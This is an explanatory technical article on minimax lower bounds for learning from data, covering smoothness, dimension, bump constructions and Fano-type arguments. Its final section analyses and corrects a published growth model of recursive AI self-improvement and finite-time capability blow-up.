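# Minimax lower bounds on learning from data, and how far they limit the speed of AI progress

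## What a minimax lower bound says

A minimax lower bound is a theorem that any method learning from n examples, including methods nobody has invented yet, must have at least a certain average error on some problem in a given class. For many classes, this minimum error falls only as a power of n, so each further halving of the error requires more additional data than the last.

Large language models have improved partly by training on more examples. Some authors argue that a limit on how fast any method can learn also limits what more data can do for AI, and that adding data therefore cannot drive runaway growth in capability. Whether they are right depends a good deal on exactly what minimax lower bounds rule out.

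### Irreducible loss and excess risk

Suppose an agronomist wants to predict the wheat yield of a field, in tonnes per hectare, from three measurements: rainfall, mean temperature and soil nitrogen. Write x for the measurements and y for the yield. The usual model, which *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) adopts along with most of the literature, is

y = f(x) + noise,

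where f is an unknown function and the noise averages zero. The noise stands for hail, pests and whatever else the three measurements miss. The agronomist has records of n past fields. The theory treats them as independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that the noise in one field carries no information about the noise in another, and future fields come from the same distribution as past ones. Bach (2020), in *Introduction to supervised learning*, a set of lecture notes, calls these assumptions "never met in practice", which does not stop anyone from using them.

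Call the agronomist's predictor g. Its squared error on one field is (y − g(x))². Since y − g(x) is the noise plus f(x) − g(x), squaring it gives three terms, and the cross term averages to zero because the noise does so at every x. That leaves

expected squared error = variance of the noise + average of (f(x) − g(x))².

The variance of the noise is the irreducible loss, which even someone who knew f exactly would incur. The remainder is the excess risk, the expected error of g on new cases minus the lowest expected error any predictor could have. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes, the irreducible loss is 0.25. A predictor with an expected squared error of 0.29 then has an excess risk of 0.04, so its predictions differ from f by roughly 0.2 tonnes on a typical field.

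More records of the same kind can reduce only the excess risk. A fourth measurement, such as the sowing date, could also lower the irreducible loss, because some of what counted as noise would become predictable. But that changes the problem, and a bound for the three-measurement problem doesn't apply to the new one.

"Excess risk" can also mean, more narrowly, the excess over the best predictor in a restricted set, such as all straight-line formulas. Kandasamy uses this definition at one point in *Lower Bounds*, the slides of a graduate course. It gives a smaller number because it leaves out the best formula's own error. The regression theorems compare with f itself.

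### The minimax risk

An estimator is any rule that turns the n records into a predictor. This includes a straight-line fit, a neural network with a trillion parameters, and a rule that ignores the records and always predicts six tonnes. The definition sets no limit on computation, so a lower bound that holds for all estimators holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

If f equals six everywhere, the six-tonne rule has zero excess risk before the agronomist has recorded a single field, and no method can beat it. So no method is best for every possible f. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Minimax Theory*, considers two ways to compare methods. One is to average each method's error over many possible truths, which requires someone to choose the weights. The other, the minimax approach, is to judge each method by the truth on which it does worst.

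The worst case is hopeless, though, unless the possible truths are restricted. Bach's notes give a short proof for yes-or-no labels. Suppose there are k equally likely kinds of input, and a coin toss fixes the label of each kind in advance. After n examples a learner has seen at most n of the k kinds, and on the others any guess is right half the time. The expected error rate is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/k)^n. With a thousand examples and a million kinds of input, this is 0.4995, hardly better than guessing, even though a perfect predictor exists. A stronger theorem, by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, shows that the error can go to zero as slowly as one likes. *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) cites this theorem as the reason any result on rates must first restrict the possible truths.

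That restricted set is the function class, F. For the agronomist it might contain every function whose predicted yield changes by no more than some fixed amount per millimetre of rain, per degree and per unit of nitrogen. Write D for the n records and A for a method, so that A(D) is the predictor that A produces from them. The minimax risk is

M(n) = inf_A sup_{f ∈ F} E‖A(D) − f‖²

The double bars with the square stand for the excess risk, the average squared distance between the predictor and f. E is the average over the random draw of the records. "Sup" (supremum) and "inf" (infimum) are the largest and smallest values, though methods may only get arbitrarily close to them. A method's worst case is its largest expected excess risk over all possible truths f in F, and the minimax risk is the smallest worst case that any method can achieve. The method may use the fact that f lies in F, but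 it doesn't know which member f is. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) treats the minimax risk as the benchmark for every estimator over the class.

### Upper and lower bounds

Statisticians can rarely compute M(n) exactly, so they bound it from above and below. To prove an upper bound, they show that one method's excess risk stays below some value for every f in F. To prove a lower bound, they show that every method's excess risk exceeds some value for at least one f in F. When the two bounds shrink at the same speed, *Minimax Lower Bounds* (Castro and Singh, 2007) calls that speed the optimal rate of convergence.

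No method can guarantee doing better than the lower bound on every member of the class, but a method may still do far better on many of them, as the six-tonne rule does on one.

Kandasamy's simplest case shows how to prove a bound that holds for all methods. Suppose the agronomist ignores the measurements and estimates only the average yield of a wheat variety, from n noisy harvests with noise variance σ². The sample mean has expected squared error σ²/n whatever the true average is, so σ²/n is an upper bound on the best achievable worst-case error. The lower bound relies on the fact that a method's worst error is at least as large as its average error under any weighting of the possible truths. For a bell-shaped weighting with variance τ², the best possible method has average error 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²). No method's worst-case error can be below this figure, for any τ. As τ grows, the figure rises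 towards σ²/n, so the best lower bound equals the upper bound.

Upper and lower bounds usually match only up to a constant factor. For the bias of a coin after n tosses, the observed frequency of heads has a worst-case squared error of 1/(4n), while Kandasamy's lower bound is 1/(4n + 8√n + 4). At a hundred tosses these are 0.0025 and 0.0021. An estimator that pulls the observed frequency slightly towards one half attains the lower bound exactly. The improvement is about a sixth at a hundred tosses and fades as n grows, and the error still falls as 1/n. As is typical when the bounds match up to a constant, a better estimator for a fixed class of problems can improve the constant but not the exponent.

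### How much data an exponent costs

Suppose the excess risk follows the law c·n^(-r), where c is a constant and r is the decay exponent. Setting this equal to a target error e and solving for n gives

n = (c/e)^(1/r).

This is the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach error e. Halving e multiplies it by 2^(1/r), whatever c is.

| Decay exponent r | Data needed to halve the excess risk | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
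|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

If c·n^(-r) is only a lower bound on the minimax risk, then any method needs at least (c/e)^(1/r) examples to guarantee error e across the class. Halving the error takes 2^(1/r) times as many examples only where the error actually falls as n^(-r). A method whose error is still far above the bound may halve it with a much smaller increase in data. The exponents also depend on the measure of error. An excess risk that falls as n^(-2/3) corresponds to a typical distance from f that falls as n^(-1/3), and both appear in the literature.

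In a parametric problem, a fixed, finite list of unknown numbers determines f. An agronomist who knew that yield is a weighted sum of the three measurements plus a constant would have four numbers to estimate. Ordinary least squares then has an excess risk of about 4σ²/n, which with σ² = 0.25 is 0.01 after 100 fields and 0.005 after 200. Here r = 1, so doubling the data halves the excess risk. More unknowns increase the constant but don't change the exponent. For example, when Kandasamy estimates d averages at once, the minimax risk is of order σ²d/n.

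In a nonparametric problem, the class constrains f only in a general way, such as by limiting its slope, and a finite list of numbers can't specify f. Then r is typically below 1. Kandasamy gives an example with a single input between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most L, where the task is to estimate f only at the point ½. Almost no record lies exactly at ½, so the natural method averages the records within a distance h of it. Noise adds about σ²/(nh) to the squared error, and the variation of f within the window adds at most L²h². Widening the window reduces the first term but increases the second. Their sum is smallest when h is proportional to n^(-1/3), and the squared error then falls as n^(-2/3).

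No other method can guarantee a faster rate. To see why, we can compare a function that is zero everywhere with one that is zero except for a small tent of height δ over the point ½. Because of the slope limit, the tent is only 2δ/L wide at its base, so few records fall under it, and each of those differs between the two cases by at most δ. The total evidence for distinguishing the functions grows as nδ³. If δ is a suitable multiple of n^(-1/3), every test mistakes one function for the other with probability at least 1/8 in one of the two cases. An estimator that was reliably much closer than δ to the true value would give a better test, so a squared error of order δ², or n^(-2/3), is unavoidable. Castro and Singh obtain the same rate for estimating the whole curve.

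With one input, each halving of the error takes only 2.8 times the data. With more inputs, it takes more. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) restates the general result, proved by Stone in 1982, that the exponent is close to zero when the number of inputs is large compared with the smoothness of f.

### Language models and scaling laws

A language model is also a predictor that learns from examples, with text in place of fields. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In pretraining, its first and longest phase of training, it learns to assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. So x is the text so far and y is the next token. The pretraining loss, which replaces squared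 error, is the average, over unseen text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The exponential of this loss is called the perplexity. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, is a perplexity of 7.4, about the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Part of this loss is irreducible too, because the text so far doesn't always determine the next token.

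Researchers have found that this loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and they call the regularities scaling laws. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review them. When the model is large enough not to be the bottleneck, the loss after training on n tokens is roughly

loss(n) ≈ irreducible loss + (n₀/n)^a,

where n₀ and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters and for the amount of computation. The formula has the same shape as an irreducible loss plus c·n^(-r), and it is tempting to read a as r. But a describes how particular networks did on particular text, whereas r comes from a proof about the hardest member of a class. The fitted exponents are not constants of nature either. Lavie and colleagues note that they can change with the way developers preprocess the data, and that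 even the power-law form may be an artefact of fits with too little freedom.

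## How smoothness and dimension set the exponent

With one input and a limit on slope, the minimax risk falls as n^(-2/3). For functions of d inputs with smoothness s, the general law is

M(n) ≈ c·n^(-2s/(2s+d)),

so the decay exponent is r = 2s/(2s+d), which is 2/3 when s and d are both 1. More smoothness raises the exponent and more inputs lower it. To prove the floor, one hides so many small bumps in f that n examples can't find them all. The argument needs little beyond the arithmetic of averages.

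### What smoothness means

A function has smoothness 1 if its slope never exceeds some limit, and smoothness 2 if the slope itself changes at a limited rate. In general, smoothness s means that the s-th derivatives stay within a fixed bound. This helps a learner because a simple formula then approximates f well near any given point. Within a distance h of that point, a function of smoothness 1 differs from a constant by at most a fixed multiple of h, and a function of smoothness 2 differs from a straight line (or a plane, with more inputs) by at most a fixed multiple of h².

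Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, uses this property to define smoothness s. Within a distance h of the point of interest, f may differ from some polynomial of degree below s by at most M·h^s, where M is a constant. This definition also covers fractional values of s, such as 1.5. At h = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.1M for s = 1 and 0.0001M for s = 4.

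### The bump construction

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the d-dimensional unit cube and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. We divide the cube into h^(-d) cells of side h. In each cell we place a bump that falls to zero at the cell's walls, and we toss a coin to decide whether it points up or down. Each pattern of signs gives one possible true function f. The learner knows the cells and the shape of the bumps, but not the signs.

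Smoothness limits the height of the bumps. Narrowing a bump by a factor h multiplies its s-th derivative by h^(-s). To keep that derivative within its bound, the height must be multiplied by h^s. So a bump in a cell of side h can be at most about h^s high, which is lower for smoother classes.

About n·h^d of the n records fall in any one cell. Records from other cells carry no information about its sign, because the coin tosses were independent. Averaging n·h^d records leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1/√(n·h^d). The sign stays hidden as long as the bump is no higher than this, which means h^s < 1/√(n·h^d), or

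n·h^(2s+d) < 1,

where the 1 stands for some constant. The choice h = n^(-1/(2s+d)) puts every cell right at this limit. Even the best method then gets the sign wrong in a fixed fraction of the cells, and in each of those its squared error is about h^(2s). It could refuse to guess and predict zero, but then it misses by the full height of the bump everywhere, which costs about as much. Averaged over the cube, the excess risk is therefore of order

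h^(2s) = n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

The worst pattern of signs is at least as bad as the average one, so the same floor holds for the worst case.

With a million examples, smoothness 1 and ten inputs, h is 1,000,000^(-1/12), or about 0.32. This gives about 100,000 cells, each with about ten examples. The average of ten examples has noise of about 0.32, the same as the height of a bump. If all ten lay where the bump has its full height, the best guess at its sign would be wrong 16% of the time. Bumps taper, so the actual error rate is higher. The squared error is about 0.1, up to constants.

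To halve that error, h must shrink by a factor of √2, which multiplies the number of cells by 32. The bumps are also lower, so determining the sign of each one takes twice as many examples. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data.

The constants ignored so far do not affect the exponent, but they greatly change the size of the bound in ten dimensions. With a slope limit of 1, a bump can be no taller at any point than the distance to the nearest wall, and in ten dimensions almost every point of a cell is close to some wall. The average squared height of the tallest permitted bump is h²/264, compared with h²/12 in one dimension. Repeating the calculation with this figure gives about 1,000 cells of side one half, and a floor somewhat below 0.001. A simple method that averages the records in each of those cells guarantees an error of about 0.03, of which the noise contributes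 0.001 and the variation of f inside a cell contributes at most h²/π², or 0.025. The minimax risk is therefore certainly below 0.1, but it could lie anywhere between the floor and about 0.03.

Choosing where to collect the records doesn't help, because n records still have to cover the same cells. *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning* (Adcock, Maier and Parhi, 2026) proves lower bounds that hold even when the learner chooses the best possible inputs. In d dimensions, these bounds give the usual rate for functions with a slope limit.

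### What Le Cam, Fano and Assouad add

Three standard techniques, named after Lucien Le Cam, Patrice Assouad and Robert Fano, turn the claim that the sign stays hidden into a statement about every possible method.

Le Cam's method compares just two possible truths. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. No test can tell the two truths apart with total error below 1 − TV, and it follows that every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least

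⅛ · (distance between the truths)² · (1 − TV).

The argument with one tent over the point ½ was of this kind. Stone uses a single bump in d dimensions and obtains the exponent 2s/(2s+d) for the squared error at one point. For the error over the whole cube, comparing two possible true functions is not enough. If they differ in only one cell, their average squared distance is h^(2s)·h^d, which equals 1/n at the chosen h, so the method would give a lower bound of order 1/n, which is far too low.

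Assouad's lemma makes the same comparison in every cell at once. For each cell, it fixes all the other signs and bounds how often the best test gets that cell's sign wrong. Adding these bounds over m cells shows that every method gets at least (m/2)(1 − TV) signs wrong on average for some pattern, where TV now refers to patterns that differ in a single cell. With 100,000 cells and a TV of one half, that is at least 25,000 wrong signs on average, and their errors add because the cells don't overlap.

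Fano's inequality comes from the theory of communication, and treats the learner as someone who has to identify one message out of N. Patterns that differ in only a few cells are too similar for this purpose. However, a counting result called the Varshamov–Gilbert bound guarantees at least 2^(m/8) patterns of which any two differ in at least an eighth of the cells. With 100,000 cells, that leaves at least 2^12,500 patterns, so a learner that identifies the right one has to extract at least 12,500 bits from the records. Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints*, write the inequality out for regression. If N functions lie more than ε apart, then every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least

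(ε²/4) · (1 − (I + log 2)/log N),

where I is the information that the records carry about which function is the true one. For noise variance σ², I is at most n/(2σ²) times the largest squared distance from the N functions to some common reference function. Functions that are close together but numerous therefore give a high floor, because the records say little about them and there is much to find out.

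Kandasamy, in *Nonparametric Methods*, works through this proof for one input and a slope of at most L, keeping every constant. Multiplying the constants gives a lower bound on the error of about 0.0008·L^(2/3)·σ^(4/3)·n^(-2/3). For evenly spread inputs, averaging the records in a window guarantees an error of at most about 2·L^(2/3)·σ^(4/3)·n^(-2/3). Both bounds depend on the slope, the noise and the sample size in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of about 2,400.

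### Counting the functions that can be told apart

The bumps are convenient but not essential. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, show that the rate depends only on how many distinguishable functions the class contains. Let M(ε) be the logarithm of the largest number of functions in the class that all lie at least ε apart. This is the metric entropy of the class. The critical distance ε solves

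n·ε² = M(ε).

The left side is roughly the information that n examples provide about functions a distance ε apart, and the right side is the information a learner needs to single out one of them. For bounded functions with Gaussian noise, and for classes rich enough that M(ε) grows at least as a power of 1/ε, the ε that solves the equation gives both a lower bound and a matching upper bound, so the minimax risk is of order ε².

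The bumps make it easy to see what M(ε) is for smooth functions. Bumps of height ε need cells of side ε^(1/s). The cube holds ε^(-d/s) such cells, and each offers a choice between up and down. So M(ε) is of order ε^(-d/s), and balancing it against n·ε² gives

ε² = n^(-2/(2 + d/s)).

The rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)) can also be written as n^(-2/(2+d/s)), so its exponent depends on the smoothness s and the number of inputs d only through the ratio d/s. Doubling both leaves the exponent unchanged.

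Mathematicians had already worked out M(ε) for many classes for other reasons, so there is no need to construct a new set of bumps for each one. Yang and Barron's examples include monotone functions and certain neural network classes.

The recipe fails for small classes. If k unknown numbers determine f, then M(ε) grows only as k·log(1/ε), and the balance gives a risk of order k·log(n)/n instead of the correct k/n. Prasadan and Neykov avoid this by counting only functions inside a ball of radius ε that lie a fixed fraction of ε apart. For k unknown numbers, the logarithm of this local count is of order k at every ε, so the extra log n disappears. They prove that the local version gives the minimax rate for a wide range of classes, including some whose members have no common upper limit.

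### Stone's rate and the cost of halving the error

A floor matters mainly if some method comes near it. One such method extends the window average from the one-input case by fitting a polynomial of degree below s, instead of a constant, in each window of side h. The polynomial differs from f by about h^s, and noise adds an error of about 1/√(n·h^d). These are the same two quantities as in the bump argument, so the same h balances them and the upper bound has the same exponent as the floor.

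Stone proved this for the error at a single point. *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) extended it to the whole function. The 1982 result uses unsquared distance, so the exponent is half as large, s/(2s+d). For the largest error at any input, the rate is slightly slower because n/log n replaces n.

Derivatives are harder to estimate than the function itself. The agronomist may want to know how much the yield rises per extra unit of nitrogen, which is a slope. For a first derivative, the s in the numerator of Stone's formula becomes s − 1. With three measurements and smoothness 2, the squared error of the slope falls as n^(-2/7), while that of the predicted yield falls as n^(-4/7).

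The cost of halving the excess risk, 2^(1/r), works out here as 2 × 2^(d/(2s)).

| Smoothness s | Inputs d | Ratio d/s | Decay exponent r | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2/5 | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1/6 | 64 times |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1/51 | 2 × 10^15 times |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1/6 | 64 times |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 times |

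The row with 100 inputs and smoothness 1 shows the "curse of dimensionality", in which learning becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. But the exponent is the same for 10 inputs with smoothness 1 as for 100 inputs with smoothness 10, so adding inputs doesn't worsen the exponent if smoothness grows in proportion.

The formula also assumes that f may depend on all d inputs in any smooth way, and that the inputs fill the cube. The exponent can be much better if the inputs vary in fewer directions or the function combines simple parts. Measured exponents are distinct from these theoretical ones.

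### Labels without noise

The exponent changes if the labels are exact. One record under a bump is then enough to settle its sign, and a bump can hide only in a cell that contains no record at all. With 2n cells, at least n are empty wherever the records lie. So h is about n^(-1/d), and the floor is of order

h^(2s) = n^(-2s/d).

With one input and smoothness 1, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 2. With ten inputs it rises only from 1/6 to 1/5, and with 100 inputs from 1/51 to 1/50.

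Without noise, halving the error multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(d/(2s)), half the factor with noise. Smaller bumps still mean more cells, but each cell no longer needs more examples. For ten inputs the factor falls from 64 to 32, and for 100 inputs from 2 × 10^15 to 10^15. So in high dimensions the main difficulty is that the examples don't cover the space, and cleaning up the labels does little about that.

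Stone remarks that the usual bound probably fails if the noise shrinks to zero at the point of interest. Small noise can also cause a problem for the window method. For one input, Nemirovski's *Topics in Non-Parametric Statistics* requires the window to be at least 1/n wide, since a narrower one may contain no record. When the noise is small, the width that balances the two errors can be less than 1/n.

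Setting the two rates equal shows that the excess risk falls as it would with exact labels until it reaches roughly the variance of the noise, and then falls at the slower rate. When labels are nearly exact, the learning curve can therefore be steep at first and flatter later, with no change in the smoothness of f.

### Other measures of error

The proof above is about squared error, but language models are trained to minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a yes-or-no outcome has true probability p and the model gives it probability q. The excess log loss, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)) when q is close to p, so it behaves like squared error unless p is near 0 or 1. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the excess is 0.02. If p is 0.001 and q is 0.101, the difference in probability is the same, but the excess is 0.10.

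Yang and Barron prove that the minimax rate for estimating a probability density is the same under both losses if the density stays between two positive limits. If the density may come close to zero, their upper and lower bounds differ from n^(-r) only by powers of log n. The second case is relevant to text, where most possible next tokens have a tiny probability, but these logarithmic factors affect the rate much less than d/s does.

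The exponent also stays the same when the goal is to predict a whole distribution rather than one number. In *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2022) study a score used by weather forecasters that measures the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and what happened. For distributions that change with the inputs at smoothness s ≤ 1, they again find the rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)). They derive the lower bound using only outcomes with two possible values, for which the score reduces to squared error.

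Classification is different because a classifier only has to decide which label is more likely, so an error in the estimated probability matters only if it changes that decision. Let η(x) be the probability of one label minus the probability of the other at input x. A wrong decision at x adds |η(x)| to the excess risk, so mistakes near an even split add little. They are also rare if few inputs lie near an even split. The margin condition makes this precise by requiring that the probability of 0 < |η(x)| ≤ t be at most a constant times t^α, so a larger α means fewer inputs near an even split.

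If a method estimates η to within ε, it can go wrong only where |η| is below ε. Such inputs have a probability of order ε^α, and the excess risk at each is at most ε, so the overall excess risk is of order ε^(α+1). With smoothness 2, ε is about n^(-2/(d+4)), which suggests an exponent of 2(α+1)/(d+4).

Zhao and Lai (2019), in *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, show that a majority vote among the nearest records achieves this exponent or comes arbitrarily close to it. They assume, roughly, that the smoothness is 2 and that the density of inputs stays above some positive level. With ten inputs and α = 1, the exponent is 2/7, the same as for squared error, so halving the excess error rate takes about 11 times the data. With α = 3, the exponent is 4/7 and halving takes 3.4 times the data. With no margin, the exponent would be 1/7 and halving would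 take 128 times the data. The exponent can therefore differ considerably for the same records and the same smoothness, depending on what counts as an error.

The density of the inputs matters too. If it has long tails, the nearest records to an unusual input are far away and may have little relevance to it. Zhao and Lai show that the ordinary nearest-neighbour method then converges more slowly than the minimax rate, and that using fewer neighbours where records are sparse achieves that rate.

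### Infinitely many inputs

Sometimes the input is a function. An engineer might want to predict how heat spreads through a plate from a map of its conductivity at every point. Such a map has infinitely many degrees of freedom, and the engineer has to learn an operator, a rule that turns one function into another.

Adcock and colleagues consider operators whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in their input. They prove that the minimax risk for these operators doesn't fall as any power of the sample size. The finite-dimensional rate makes this plausible. The class includes operators that depend on only the first d directions of their input, for any d. For these, the exponent is at most 2/(2+d), which approaches zero as d grows.

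It helps if the later directions vary little, but never enough to restore a power law. When the variance along successive directions shrinks as a power of their position in the list, the upper bound in the paper falls only as a power of log n. Where the error falls as 1/log n, halving it means squaring the sample size, for example from a million examples to a trillion. The true rate might be better, since the lower bound here is well below the upper one.

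Adcock and colleagues find that when the dimension d is infinite, assuming any finite number s of bounded derivatives changes only the constants in the minimax rate. This agrees with the role of d/s, which is then infinite for every finite s.

### Samples too small for the rate

All these rates describe what happens as n grows with s and d fixed. Their constants depend on s and d, and can matter more than the exponent at realistic sample sizes.

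The simplest case is one input and a very smooth function f. The rate n^(-2s/(2s+1)) improves with s, but *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (Zhu, 2021) shows that a method should use every derivative f has only when n exceeds s^(2s+1). With fewer examples, the minimax risk is of order log n/(n·log log n), whatever s is, and the best method uses only about log n/(2·log log n) derivatives. The threshold is 32 examples for s = 2, 49 million for s = 5 and 10^21 for s = 10.

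With a million examples, a learner should therefore use about two derivatives even if f has ten. Ignoring constants, the usual formula for s = 10 gives an error of 1.9 × 10^(-6) and Zhu's gives 5.3 × 10^(-6), so the usual formula understates the error here. Zhu cites Marron's simulations of a related problem, density estimation, in which a method that assumed more smoothness did worse than a simpler one for sample sizes between 70 and 10,000 and better only above 10,000.

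With many inputs the thresholds become enormous. In the table's row for 100 inputs and smoothness 10, halving the error takes only 64 times the data. The method that achieves this fits a polynomial of degree nine in every window. With 100 variables, such a polynomial has about four trillion coefficients, so each window needs at least that many examples to determine the fit. The favourable exponent is correct, but for this method it applies only to samples larger than anyone could collect.

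The lower bound has a similar problem in the row with 100 inputs and smoothness 1. With a slope limit of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, a trillion examples give h = 0.76, and a cube of side 1 can't be divided into cells of side 0.76. Even halving each side produces 2^100 cells, and h doesn't fall to one half until there are about 5 × 10^30 examples. The factor of 2 × 10^15 per halving of the error applies beyond that point.

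A lower bound still holds for smaller samples. At a trillion examples, the bumps can vary in 37 of the inputs and ignore the other 63. These bumps fit into cells of side one half, and one can use them to prove that no method can guarantee an excess risk much below 0.0001. Predicting the overall average everywhere guarantees an excess risk of about 0.1. The minimax risk for a trillion examples therefore lies roughly between 0.0001 and 0.1, but the exponent 1/51 does not show how fast it is falling at that sample size.

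## Whether a floor on error caps the speed of progress

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) examines when AI systems that help to improve themselves could reach infinite capability in finite time. It uses a minimax lower bound to argue that data contribute less to such runaway growth than one might expect, formalizing the idea that progress from data must slow down if each halving of the excess risk takes 2^(1/r) times as much data. The derivation contains a logical error and an algebraic error. A floor on error does limit growth, though, and in one respect it limits growth more than the paper concludes.

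### The growth model

Jafari and colleagues describe capability by a single number I and assume that it grows at a rate of roughly

dI/dt = I^q · η^γ · C^α · D^β,

with a similar factor for energy. Here η is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute (the amount of computation) and D is the amount of data. The exponents give the strength of each influence. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much data doubles the rate of growth.

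The feedback comes from the other direction. More capable systems can find better algorithms and earn the money for more computers and data, so η, C and D grow with I. If η grows as I^ξ and D grows as I^u, the right-hand side becomes a single power of I, with exponent

p = q + γξ + βu + (similar terms for compute and energy).

This is the total feedback elasticity. Doubling the capability multiplies its rate of growth by 2^p.

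Suppose capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 unit per year. With p = 1, it grows exponentially and reaches 148 after five years. With p = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into the same five years, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. With p = 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, so capability always stays finite. It still reaches 58 after five years and 1,024 after ten, so ruling out blow-up does not rule out very fast growth.

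Economists' models of research have the same threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a standard one, given here in different notation, in which software quality A grows at the rate A^(1−b)·L^m. L is research labour, m is the return to it, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to A, so the total exponent is 1 − b + m, which exceeds 1 when m exceeds b. If the difference is 0.39, the proportional growth rate of A rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise finds that growth keeps accelerating only if the returns to research exceed 1. They might not, partly because researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

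The formula for A has no separate term for data. Jafari and colleagues include one, and the minimax bound applies to that term.

### Subtracting r from the data exponent

Suppose the excess risk after N examples is at least c·N^(-r). Jafari and colleagues infer that each additional example can reduce the error by at most a multiple of N^(-r-1), the rate at which this floor falls. They then take N to be proportional to D and conclude that data can contribute a factor of at most D^(β−r), rather than D^β, to the growth of capability.

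To see what this would do, let q = 0.4, γξ = 0.3 and β = 0.5. Let data grow in proportion to capability, so that u = 1, and let compute and energy add nothing. The total is 1.2, and capability blows up. With r = 0.3, the data term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The total is then 0.9, and the blow-up disappears. (Jafari and colleagues also shrink every resource exponent by a factor 1 − ρ, where ρ describes diminishing returns along the learning curve. Since ρ and r largely describe the same thing, using both counts it twice, and the example leaves ρ out.)

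For harder problems, however, the rule puts the total back above the threshold. The total is 1.1 with r = 0.1, and 1.18 with r = 1/51, the exponent for 100 inputs and a limit on slope. The rule therefore implies that the harder something is to learn from data, the more easily learning it would blow up. This can't be right, and Jafari and colleagues themselves conclude the opposite, using no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a tiny r makes blow-up less likely.

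### The level of a curve and its slope

The error of logic is in the first step. A lower bound on a curve doesn't limit how steeply the curve can fall.

Suppose the floor on error is N^(-1/6), where N is the number of examples, so the floor is 0.1 at a million examples. A learner's error can stay at 1 until N reaches a million and then drop to 0.1 by 1.1 million, without touching the floor. During the drop, each example reduces the error by 9 × 10^(-6) on average. The floor falls by about 1.7 × 10^(-8) per example at that point, so the error falls about 540 times as fast. A learner could produce such a drop by predicting the overall average until it has a million examples and then fitting a more detailed model.

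The floor limits the total gain. No curve above it can get to 0.1 before a million examples, however it gets there. After the drop, our curve has used up nearly all its room, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 64 million examples. More generally, if the error starts at e₀, its average exponent between the first example and the N-th is at most

r + log(e₀/c)/log N.

The second term shrinks toward zero as N grows, so no learner can average a better exponent than r in the long run. Over any limited stretch, though, a learner can do far better by bringing its error closer to the floor.

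That distance can be large, even where the theory is strongest. Kandasamy's two bounds for one input have constants a factor of 2,400 apart, so they don't rule out a method that cuts its error by a factor of 3,800 during a single doubling of the data. Presumably no sensible method does this, but ruling it out requires a further premise, such as that the learning curve already follows a smooth power law, and the minimax theorem doesn't supply one.

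### Redoing the calculation on the floor

Suppose we grant that premise, and the excess risk is exactly c·D^(-r). Its slope is then r·c·D^(-r-1), and the chain rule gives the speed at which it falls over time:

speed of fall = r·c·D^(-r-1) · dD/dt.

Jafari and colleagues write D^(-r)·dD/dt here, omitting a factor of 1/D. They omit the same factor a few lines earlier, when they treat a general learning curve.

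If data double every year and r is 0.3, each year's reduction in error is 19% smaller than the previous year's under the correct formula. If the factor is omitted, each year's reduction is 62% larger. The omission greatly overstates how much data help, which works against the conclusion that Jafari and colleagues want to draw.

The exponent β also has no role in the corrected formula. The learning curve, the rate at which data arrive and the way capability depends on error together determine how data affect capability, and β is another description of that effect. Subtracting r from β combines two descriptions of the same effect, so the difference has no clear meaning.

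Harder problems have a smaller r, so D^(-r-1) declines more slowly, and the exponent alone makes the returns to data look more durable. But the whole expression is also multiplied by r, which reduces the returns when r is small. On an easy problem, the returns shrink quickly in absolute terms only because a good learner soon has little error left to remove. Whether that should count as slow progress depends on how one converts error into capability.

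### How fast the cap can rise

One reasonable choice is to let capability be minus the logarithm of the excess risk, so that every halving of the error adds the same amount. The floor then says directly that

I ≤ r·log D + constant.

This uses only the level of the error, which is what the theorem provides, so the objection about slopes doesn't arise.

If data double every year and r is 0.3, the cap rises by 0.21 per year, so the error can halve at most once every 3.3 years on average. A learner that starts well above the floor can improve faster, but only for a while. If data arrive at a constant rate instead, the cap rises only as r·log t, where t is time.

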